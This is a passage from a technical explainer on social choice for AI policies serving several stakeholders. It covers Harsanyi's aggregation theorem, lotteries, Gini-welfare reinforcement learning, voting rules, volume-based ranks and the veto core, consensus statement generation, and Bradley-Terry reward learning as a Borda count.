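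The theorem does not require equal weights. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 make A the best policy, and weights of 1, 1 and 2 make C the best. Both sets of weights satisfy every premise.

The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Suppose two groups of users consider a new moderation policy that will give 10 points to one group and nothing to the other. Each group is 80% sure it will win, so each expects 8 points and prefers the new policy to the current one, which gives both groups 6. But the new policy is certain to reduce the total from 12 points to 10. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish respecting unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves from respecting them afterwards. A group can do both when the probabilities are agreed, but in general not when they are matters of opinion. Pitis suggests evaluating every stakeholder's utility with the probabilities of the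 system that acts for them. This makes sense if the system is better informed than the stakeholders, but it overrides what they say they want.

### The dispute over what the theorem shows

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe choices between gambles and need not measure well-being.

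Suppose two people dislike risk, and each chooses between gambles by maximising the expected square root of their own well-being. A utilitarian who adds up well-being prefers an outcome with levels of 9 and 1, which total 10, to one with levels of 4 and 4, which total 8. The von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are 3 and 1 in the first outcome and 2 and 2 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights treats the outcomes as equally good.

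Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the ranking also follows a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's utility is a rescaled version of their well-being. These assumptions therefore rule out the square-root case, and a utilitarian who believes in it must give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. Any other observer who accepts the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

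In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi could reasonably propose one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agreed that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but rejected the normative argument that others had built on it in Harsanyi's defence.

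Where the numbers come from matters to a developer because Harsanyi's theorem covers only utilities that represent choices between gambles. Bradley-Terry scores do not represent such choices, so the theorem does not support adding them up, even if every premise about the group holds.

### Drawing lots between policies

Policy B has the highest maximin welfare of the three, but the developer can do better by drawing lots. Using A with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.75 gives expected returns of

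0.25·(10, 7, 1) + 0.75·(3, 8, 6) = (4.75, 7.75, 4.75),

which is better for every stakeholder than (4, 4, 4). B is therefore Pareto-optimal among the three policies but not once lotteries are available. No other mixture of the three gives the worst-off stakeholder a higher expected return.

As with Noor's criteria, the lottery's welfare can depend on whether we average before or after applying the welfare function. For simplicity, we assume each policy delivers exactly the returns in the table.

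| Welfare function | Policy B | Lottery, welfare of expected returns | Lottery, expected welfare of realised returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 17.25 | 17.25 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Nash product | 64 | 174.9 | 125.5 |
| Generalised Gini | 4.0 | 5.35 | 4.83 |

The order of averaging and applying the welfare function makes no difference to the sum, but for maximin it determines whether the lottery beats B. With maximin, each order also violates one of Harsanyi's conditions. If the developer averages the returns first, B beats A and C separately but loses to a lottery between them, which violates the independence axiom. If the developer calculates the welfare of each outcome first and then averages, B beats the lottery although all three stakeholders prefer the lottery, which violates strong Pareto. Only a weighted sum satisfies both conditions for every set of options.

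*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing the order according to whether people's utility comes from a single outcome or an average over many. Someone who commutes every day may care about the average over many journeys, while a patient cares about the result of their own treatment. If a chatbot draws randomly between A and C in each conversation, a frequent user's experience will be close to the average. If the developer draws once and deploys the selected policy permanently, stakeholder 3 may always get a return of 1.

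That possibility is the main objection to calling the lottery fair. Whichever policy is drawn, someone ends up worse off than under B, since stakeholder 3 gets 1 under A and stakeholder 1 gets 3 under C. A person who thinks equality of results matters in itself can therefore prefer B while knowing that everyone would accept the lottery. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition when applied to prospects instead of results.

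A concern for fair chances leads to the opposite conclusion. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's conditions exclude this concern, because they forbid the preference, mentioned earlier, for tossing a coin to decide who gets the only hospital bed. Averaging the returns before applying the welfare function gives credit for a fair chance but ignores what happens to the loser, while averaging welfare afterwards protects against bad results but gives no credit for a fair chance. A developer who cares about both could draw lots only among policies that leave everyone above some minimum, as a later section discusses.

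### Policies that need a memory

When fairness concerns realised returns, the best action can depend on who has already benefited. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which one stakeholder has received 10 points and the other has received nothing. The final action can give either 10 points to the second stakeholder or 5 to each. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the even split has the higher welfare if we count only the remaining rewards (5 against 2). But it produces final totals of (15, 5), with a welfare of 7, while giving all 10 points to the second stakeholder produces (10, 10), with a welfare of 10. A policy based only on the present state cannot take past rewards into account, so the developer has to add them to the state.

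A policy that may randomise does not need memory to maximise the welfare of expected returns. Expected returns depend only on the occupancy measure, and with discounted rewards, every policy has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. But this equivalence covers only averages, and people can care about more than averages, as Lena does about her daily news.

Siddique and colleagues built three versions of a learning algorithm. One maximises generalised Gini welfare using only the present state, another also uses past rewards, and a third adds random choice of actions. Each learns policies for many sets of weights, so that a user can choose among them later. The researchers compared the three with existing methods, including Envelope, which maximises weighted sums, and averaged the results over five training runs.

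The tests used three simulations. In one, the policy managed sea otters and the abalone they eat, with the two species' population densities as its objectives. In another, it collected gold, gems and stones on a grid, and in the third it chose advertisements for seven products. All three Gini methods achieved higher Gini welfare than the existing methods in every simulation. This result is limited because only the Gini methods were trained to maximise Gini welfare.

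A second measure, hypervolume, is the volume of all return vectors that lie above a fixed worst case and that at least one learned policy matches or beats. It therefore measures the range and quality of the trade-offs that the policies offer, and it does not depend on the Gini function.

| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
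| Gini, present state only | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini with memory | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini with memory and randomness | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Memory and randomness clearly helped in the resource task. The version with randomness collected resources less evenly than the other two Gini versions but had the highest welfare, because it collected more overall. Gini welfare depends on both the total and how equally it is shared, so a higher score does not always mean more equal returns. Randomness also helped in the species task, although an existing method, GPI, came close with 2.82. In the advertising task, the differences are far smaller than the variation between runs.

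The theory adds little about the size of these gains. Siddique and colleagues prove that allowing memory or randomness cannot lower the best achievable welfare, but this holds simply because a policy can ignore its memory or always choose the same action. Their tests used species, minerals and products as "stakeholders", so the results do not show whether people would find the policies fair.

### Randomness in decisions about people

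*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies one-off decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Its model has a decision-maker (the lender), decision subjects (the applicants) and a social planner who judges how the applicants' utilities are distributed across social groups. An egalitarian planner minimises the differences between groups, and a maximin planner maximises the utility of the worst-off group. The method calculates the best available trade-offs between the lender's utility and the planner's before anyone chooses a policy.

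Most lenders approve every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared such rules with policies under which the probability of approval rises smoothly with the predicted chance of repayment, which is equivalent to drawing a random threshold for each applicant.

Mixing two thresholds can narrow the gap between groups. Suppose one threshold earns the lender 100 and gives two groups utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while another earns 90 and gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Using each threshold half the time earns 95 on average and gives the groups average utilities of 0.45 and 0.35. The gap is then 0.1, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 under the fixed thresholds, because each threshold favours a different group.

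The benefit of randomness depends on whether a fixed threshold could already achieve a similar compromise. According to Gupta and colleagues' theory, randomness helps an egalitarian planner when the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default. For a maximin planner to benefit, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. Ordinary loans may not meet the first condition, because a default can cost the lender more than the interest it would have earned.

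The researchers trained a neural network on each of five data sets to predict outcomes, selected the best policies on the training data and evaluated them on separate test data. The table gives the results for an egalitarian planner, with hypervolume as a share of its theoretical maximum. Shared policies apply the same rule to everyone, while group-specific policies can apply different rules to groups such as men and women.

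| Data set | Shared, fixed threshold | Shared, random | Group-specific, fixed threshold | Group-specific, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Randomness often widened the range of trade-offs, but in every data set fixed group-specific thresholds widened it much more than random shared policies did. Some of the gains from randomness shrank outside the training data. With shared policies on German Credit, randomness raised the figure from 0.18 to 0.35 in training but only from 0.29 to 0.31 in testing. For a maximin planner, randomness changed the test figures by at most 0.02.

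The planner's idea of justice also affects how much utility the lender loses. On German Credit, group-specific policies could satisfy a maximin planner while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum utility, but removing the gap between groups left the lender with less than 75%. A planner who looks only at gaps would prefer returns of (1, 1, 1) to (4, 5, 6), even though everyone is worse off with the first. Maximin and generalised Gini welfare never prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone.

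Gupta and colleagues set the applicants' utilities themselves instead of asking any applicants. They say random policies need justification, since two people with identical files can receive different decisions. One advantage of these policies is that a smooth rule gives nearly identical applicants nearly identical chances, while a threshold can accept one and reject the other with certainty. Gupta and colleagues suggest limiting randomness to cases where the prediction is uncertain. An applicant might still reasonably object to being refused a loan at random, just as Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to random selection of medicines.

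### Stakeholders who discount the future differently

Harsanyi's weighted sum creates a further problem when stakeholders differ in patience. Suppose Ana values a reward t steps ahead at 0.9ᵗ times its immediate value, and Ben values it at 0.5ᵗ. With equal weights, the group values a reward t steps ahead for both of them in proportion to 0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ. Delaying it by one more step multiplies its value by

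(0.9ᵗ⁺¹ + 0.5ᵗ⁺¹) / (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ).

This group discount rises from 0.70 at first to about 0.88 after five steps, because Ben gives the distant future so little weight that the discount depends mostly on Ana, who is more patient. Suppose the system can give both people either 8 points at one step or 10 points at the next. Five steps in advance, waiting is better, because it is worth 10 × 0.88 = 8.8. When the moment arrives, waiting is worth only 10 × 0.70 = 7, so the system abandons its plan to wait and gives both people 8 points.

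Pitis illustrates how much value an agent can lose through such reversals. In the example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The total value is 3.00 for always working, 3.20 for playing once and then always working, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays, which is worth only 1.00.

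Pitis proves that no fixed combination of the stakeholders' values avoids this in general. He adds dynamic consistency, the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences, to premises like Harsanyi's. If Ana is indifferent between two futures and Ben is not, the group's preference between them depends only on Ben. Delaying both futures must then shrink the difference in their value to the group by Ben's discount factor. If the roles are reversed, it must shrink by Ana's. The group can meet both requirements only if the two factors are equal.

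Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, the system multiplies each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's discount factor. In the example, the weights on play and work change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.9 after the first day. Always working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The system needs to store only one extra number per stakeholder.

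Consistency disadvantages Ben. After five steps his weight is about 5% of Ana's, and after ten it is about 0.3%, although he still cares as much as ever about what happens to him at that point. The system follows a plan that reflected Ben's impatience at the start, so his later wishes have almost no influence. Pitis acknowledges that, under full consistency, preferences at the first moment control decisions at all later ones.

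As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back towards their current values at each step. He tests it on a version of the work example in which the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With full consistency, the agent plays once and then works forever, ignoring the change. When the old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 under the original preferences, or 97% of the maximum of 3.20. Pitis leaves open how to choose the rate at which past preferences lose influence.

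### When a policy changes what people want

The agent's tastes in that example change on their own, but a policy can also change people's tastes. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) models this by treating everyone's current utility functions as the state. Each action affects which utility functions people will have next.

A set of conditions that doesn't involve lotteries can also justify a utilitarian reward. The conditions include a Pareto principle and a requirement that people's names make no difference. The ranking of two options must also depend only on the utilities of those options, and it must stay the same if we add a constant to one person's utilities or multiply everyone's by the same factor. Together, these conditions imply that the reward at each step ranks actions by the sum of current utilities. They give everyone equal weight, which Harsanyi's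 theorem does not, but only by assuming that one unit of utility means the same for everyone.

Kulkarni and Neth's conditions also allow the reward to be any increasing function of the sum, and the choice of function matters when rewards add up over time. Suppose one policy produces total utilities of 16 today and 0 tomorrow, and another produces 7 on both days. Without discounting, the first policy is better if the reward is each day's total, by 16 to 14, but the second is better if the reward is the square root of that total, by about 5.3 to 4.

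A policy that maximises long-run welfare may also choose an action that everyone currently opposes. Suppose two users of a news app each get 5 points a day from serious reporting and 3 from gossip. If the app shows them gossip today, their tastes will change and each will get 9 points a day from it from tomorrow. Serious reporting totals 10 points every day, while gossip totals 6 today and 18 on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the welfare-maximising policy shows gossip, although both users would reject it today.

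Other researchers had proposed that a group's policy should never choose an option when everyone currently prefers another. Kulkarni and Neth reject this rule for long-run decisions, and some cases support them. For example, a class of beginners might all prefer to skip piano practice but later be glad that their teacher insisted. However, the mathematics is the same for the piano lessons and the gossip. In both cases, the calculation counts the satisfaction of people whose tastes the policy has changed, and assumes that their utilities before and after the change are on the same scale.

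An analyst can at least calculate the policy's returns under people's original utility functions as well as their later ones. The gossip policy is worth 6 points a day under the users' original utility functions and 10 under their later ones. A gap like this shows that a policy performs well by changing what people want, and the developer can then ask those affected whether they would welcome the change.

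## Voting over policies

If a developer knows how each stakeholder ranks policies A, B and C but does not trust the scales of their returns, the developer can treat the stakeholders as voters. Plurality counts how many voters rank each policy first. The Borda count gives a policy one point for every policy that a voter ranks below it. Pairwise majority compares the policies two at a time.

| Rule | A | B | C |
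|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first places | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda: points | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairwise majority: contests won | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three rules choose C. Doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest sum of returns, but it cannot change the vote, because nobody's ranking changes. For the same reason, the vote does not reflect how much people stand to lose. Stakeholder 1 gets 10 from A and 3 from C, and C would still win if A were worth 1,000 to her.

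### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can combine everyone's rankings of some alternatives into one social ranking. He proved that no procedure meets all five of the conditions below when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* sets out these conditions, and each condition fails under some familiar procedure.

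| Condition | Requirement | A procedure that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for every combination of individual rankings | Pairwise majority, used only where preferences are single-peaked |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a cycle | Pairwise majority, used for all preferences |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group | A ranking fixed in advance |
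| Non-dictatorship | No person's strict preferences always become the group's | Following one stakeholder |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | The Borda count |

Adding up returns avoids Arrow's theorem in another way. The theorem covers procedures that use only people's rankings, and a sum also uses the sizes of their gains and losses.

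The Borda count's violation of independence matters to a developer who chooses which policies to put to the vote. Suppose the list also includes D, with returns of (3.6, 3, 0.6), and E, with returns of (3.3, 2, 0.3). Both are worse than B for every stakeholder. But stakeholder 1 ranks them between B and C, so adding them gives A more extra points than C. The Borda scores become 9 for A, 8 for B, 8 for C, 4 for D and 1 for E, and A wins. C still beats every other policy by majority.

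Pairwise majority has a different weakness, which is that it can produce cycles. If stakeholder 3 preferred B to C, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite, in either direction. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the three alternatives makes the cyclic rankings single-peaked. Mara's and Jon's preferences over how often the chatbot should praise flawed plans are single-peaked, since one always wants more praise and the other always wants less. However, most policies involve many separate choices and do not lie on a line.

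### Ranking a policy by volume

A real problem has far too many policies to rank. With 243 states and 6 actions, there are 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits, and infinitely many randomised ones. A developer could shortlist a few, but the example with D and E shows that the winner can depend on which policies are shortlisted.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid a shortlist by including every policy. They use the occupancy polytope O, the region of all achievable occupancy measures, and replace counting with volume. Stakeholder i's rank for a policy π is the share of the polytope that i likes no better than π:

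Fᵢ(π) = volume of {d in O : d · Rᵢ ≤ Jᵢ(π)} / volume of O.

A rank of 0.9 means that the stakeholder likes π at least as much as 90% of all policies. Multiplying Rᵢ by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves every rank unchanged.

For Mara and Jon, the polytope is a rectangle, because the chatbot can independently choose how often to praise sound plans and how often to praise flawed ones. If a policy praises all sound plans and a fraction p of the flawed ones, the policies that Mara prefers to it form a triangle in one corner, with (1 − p)²/3 of the rectangle's area. Her rank for the policy is therefore 1 − (1 − p)²/3, and by symmetry Jon's is 1 − p²/3.

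| Policy | Mara's rank | Jon's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient policy | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Strict policy | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Praise all sound plans, no flawed ones | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Praise all sound plans, half the flawed ones | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Praise every plan | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The returns always summed to 1.6, so their total could not be used to choose p. The sum of the ranks is highest at p = 0.5. This compromise comes from the shape of the polytope. Mara's return rises at a constant rate as p increases, but her rank rises more and more slowly because few policies lie near her favourite, not because of anything in her preferences.

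### The proportional veto core

With ranks defined, the developer can adapt rules from ordinary voting. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives any x% of the people the power to veto x% of the alternatives. In the version for policies, a coalition containing a share s of the stakeholders blocks π if some region fills more than 1 − s of the polytope's volume and all the coalition's members prefer every policy in that region to π. The core consists of the policies that no coalition blocks. Alamdari and colleagues add a small margin to the required volume, which guarantees that the core is not empty.

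To find a policy in the core, the algorithm has each of the n stakeholders in turn remove the part of the remaining polytope that they like least, up to slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. Some policies remain, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest total return. This last step can make the result depend on reward scales again, unless the developer first rescales each stakeholder's returns to run from 0 to 1.

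The core can contain many policies. Mara and Jon can each block any policy that they personally rank below 0.5, and together they can block any policy that another one dominates. Every policy that praises all sound plans is in the core, however it treats flawed ones, because neither Mara nor Jon ranks it below 0.67.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they used a veto core to decide which options society should permit. In their version, people cannot help to block an option they approve of. In data from a kidney allocation survey, only 8% of voters typically approved of the least popular option in the core. They fix this by dividing a coalition's size by the number of people who approve of the option. If 20 of 100 people object to an option and the other 80 approve, the objectors have a veto power of 20/80, or 25%, instead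 of 20%. Only options with majority approval can then remain in the core. Computing the entire core when there are infinitely many options is still an open problem.

### Quantile fairness and the 1/e guarantee

A policy is q-quantile fair if every stakeholder gives it a rank of at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e (about 37%) exists for any number of stakeholders with any preferences.

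The proof uses the centroid (centre of mass) of the polytope. Because returns are linear, the policies that stakeholder i likes no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centroid. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least (d/(d+1))ᵈ of the body on each side. This fraction is 1/2 for a line segment and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows. The centroid's rank is therefore at least 1/e for every stakeholder.

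No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there is one state with ℓ actions, and each of ℓ stakeholders objects to a different action. Every policy must use some action with probability at least 1/ℓ. The stakeholder who objects to that action ranks the policy at or above no more than a fraction ((ℓ−1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) of all policies, which approaches 1/e as ℓ grows. Alamdari and colleagues' example instead gives each stakeholder a favourite action, but an even mixture of the actions then has a rank of about 63% for everyone when ℓ is large, so the rewards need to be reversed to establish the limit.

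The centroid is a poor choice because it doesn't depend on what the stakeholders want. For Mara and Jon, it praises half of all plans at random and has a rank of 0.5 for both. The max-quantile rule therefore selects the policy with the highest possible minimum rank. The search tries a value of q, converts it into a minimum return for each stakeholder, and uses a linear programme to check whether any policy meets all the minimums. It then raises or lowers q and repeats.

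### Approval, plurality and Borda

Under α-approval, each stakeholder approves of every policy whose rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Plurality is the case α = 1, where stakeholders approve only of policies that are optimal for them. The Borda count chooses the policy with the highest sum of ranks.

| Rule | Result for Mara and Jon, with all sound plans praised | Difficulty in general |
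|---|---|---|
| Veto core | Any p | Polynomial time, given volume estimates |
| Max-quantile | p = 0.5 | Polynomial time, given volume estimates |
| 80% approval | Any p from 0.23 to 0.77 | NP-hard for α above 7/8, easy up to 1/e |
| Plurality | p = 0 or p = 1 | NP-hard even to approximate well |
| Borda | p = 0.5 | Unknown, but Alamdari and colleagues suspect NP-hard |

Finding the plurality winner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A network of people in which each link joins two rivals shows why. Each link becomes a state with two actions, one for each rival, and all states are equally common whatever the policy does. People are fully satisfied only if the policy picks their action in every state that involves them, so it can fully satisfy two people only if they are not rivals. Finding the plurality winner then means finding the largest group with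 no rivals in it, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

In practice, mixed-integer programmes, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, can handle moderately sized cases of all these voting rules. A max-quantile policy also gives a guarantee for Borda, because if everyone's rank is at least q, the sum of the ranks is at least a fraction q of the best possible sum.

### The warehouse simulation

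Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at each step. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. A visit returns a warehouse to normal, while unvisited warehouses tend to get worse. Stakeholders receive a penalty for incidents at the warehouses they care about, and a random factor scales each person's penalties. In one scenario, five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten stakeholders cared about random sets of warehouses.

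The table shows averages over ten random instances, with each stakeholder's returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all returns are equal. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
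| Egalitarian (maximin) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules did badly largely because of the random scaling factors. They used the original returns, which gave stakeholders with larger penalties more influence, while the evaluation removed those differences. Scale that carries no information can therefore make these rules perform much worse, but the experiment does not show that volume ranks are better than simpler remedies, such as applying maximin to the rescaled returns, which it did not test.

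Max-quantile and Borda gave almost identical results with five stakeholders. With ten, max-quantile produced more equal returns but lower Nash welfare than Borda or either approval rule.

The researchers estimated each stakeholder's ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies and fitting a smooth curve to their returns. A sample of that size cannot distinguish a policy in the top millionth from one in the top billionth, so the highest ranks depend on the fitted curve. The ranks also depend on how the policies are sampled, and choosing random action probabilities in each state does not generally give a uniform sample of the polytope.

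### Duplicate actions

Volume also depends on how the developer describes the problem. Consider a chatbot with one state and two actions, praise and criticism. Mara wants only praise and Jon wants only criticism. If the chatbot praises with probability t, Mara's rank is t and Jon's is 1 − t, so the max-quantile rule chooses t = 0.5.

Suppose the developer lists praise twice, perhaps because the software treats "Great plan" and "Great plan!" as different actions. Neither Mara nor Jon cares which version appears. The polytope changes from a line segment to a triangle, and most of its area lies where the total probability of praise is high. For a policy that gives praise with total probability t, Mara's rank falls to t² and Jon's rises to 1 − t². The ranks are now equal at t ≈ 0.71. With k copies of praise, they are equal when tᵏ = 0.5.

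| Copies of praise | Chosen probability of praise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 93% |

The proportional veto core moves the same way, since Mara can block every lower value of t and Jon can block every higher one. The chatbot's abilities and both people's wishes stay the same throughout. The 1/e guarantee also holds in every version, but the share of policies it refers to means something different in each.

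Merging identical actions solves the simplest cases, but an engineer would still have to decide when two similar actions count as one. Another possible fix is to measure volume among the achievable return vectors instead of the occupancy measures. Duplicating an action does not change which return vectors are achievable, and rescaling one person's rewards stretches the whole region evenly. But adding a stakeholder adds a dimension, which could change everyone else's ranks.

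Voting theorists call the property that fails here *independence of clones*. It requires that adding near-copies of a candidate should not change whether that candidate's group wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a group is choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and listing the Chinese restaurant twice should make no difference. Reward models have a similar problem with near-duplicate responses, as the next section explains.

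*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that repetition can sometimes be informative. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-proof rule that follows majorities selects it. The veto core lets the minority block it, because the insult makes up only 1% of what the model writes. This defence works if people have accepted the model's output as a fair starting point, but it does not apply to a list of actions whose length depends on arbitrary software design choices.

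### Scaling to language models

Alamdari and colleagues say that their methods need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of stakeholders, states and actions. The measure also seems unsuitable for language models. A model with 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, almost all gibberish. Any policy that writes readable English would therefore rank above nearly the whole polytope for every stakeholder. A polite policy and a rude one would both have ranks too close to 1 for any sample to separate them.

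Chooi and colleagues replace the uniform measure with a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model. Their algorithm draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes the statement that voter likes least, until one is left. With high probability, the remaining statement is approximately in the veto core for the whole population and the full distribution of statements. The number of samples needed depends on the precision required but not on the size of the population.

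The choice of distribution can decide the outcome. If half the voters prefer one statement and half prefer another, the veto core contains whichever one the model writes slightly more often. Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing a random member of the population and asking the model to write from that person's point of view, so that common opinions get more weight.

They tested this idea by having a language model simulate 100 voters on each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured how far its choice was from the veto core for all 100 voters. The veto-based rule came closest, as its design would suggest, and Borda came second. On every topic, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement worked fairly well for a mixed population. But when the simulated voters were all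 conservatives and the topic was abortion, a model given no information about the voters also did worse than a random pick.

### Writing a consensus statement token by token

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies social choice while a language model writes a consensus statement. It treats the writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A language model prompted with a person's written opinion represents that person. The person's reward for a token is the log-probability this model gives it, so their return for a statement is the log-probability of the whole text.

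One of their methods produces a lottery over complete statements. A person's utility for a statement is its probability under that person's model, and the method finds the lottery with the highest Nash welfare. This lottery is in the *ex-ante core*, meaning no group could do better with its proportional share of the probability. For example, two people out of four control half the probability. They can object only if some other lottery, used half the time with nothing the other half, would make at least one of them better off and neither worse off. The method then converts the lottery into a policy for choosing each next token.

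The guarantee covers only the statements the algorithm considers. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. Blair and Larson's test of the core used three possible tokens at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. They suggest choosing several tokens at a time to shorten the process, but prove that this can lose an arbitrarily large share of the Nash welfare if it removes a statement that everyone likes. The utilities also favour short texts. If a person's model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a ten-token text has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-token text about one in a million.

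To generate a single statement, Blair and Larson instead maximise the lowest return using beam search, which extends several promising drafts at once and drops the weakest at each step. They compared it with the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that generates complete statements from people's opinions and then holds a simulated vote. They measured the statement's perplexity for the worst-represented person. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the person's model predicted every token with certainty. On three issues, beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four samples and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine using the same language model.

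Beam search had an advantage in this test because it directly optimises the measured quantity. In a further test on five issues with a different model, picking the best of 50 complete samples did slightly better than beam search, with a perplexity of 7.43 against 7.84. The difference was larger when another language model calculated the perplexity (7.58 against 10.16), and the best of 50 also did better when a third model judged the outputs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selecting for the worst-off person, which does not require working token by token.

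All these results depend on whether the prompted models represent people accurately. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people who had written down their views on abortion and rated five statements. The models' probabilities correlated with the ratings, more strongly when the models saw more of each person's text, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as somewhat low even with the full text.

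## Reward learning from pooled comparisons as a voting rule

The objective used to train a reward model on pooled comparisons implicitly sets a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores. Real reward models depart from these conditions, so even guarantees that the Borda count provides can fail.

### Why Bradley-Terry training gives the Borda ranking

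Take one prompt and a pool of candidate responses. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, and let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = ½. Assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so the data reveal every P(y, z) exactly, and that the reward model can give each response any score r(y) independently of the others. Training then minimises

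L(r) = −Σ D(y) · D(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all pairs (y, z),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero:

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)] = 0, summed over all z.

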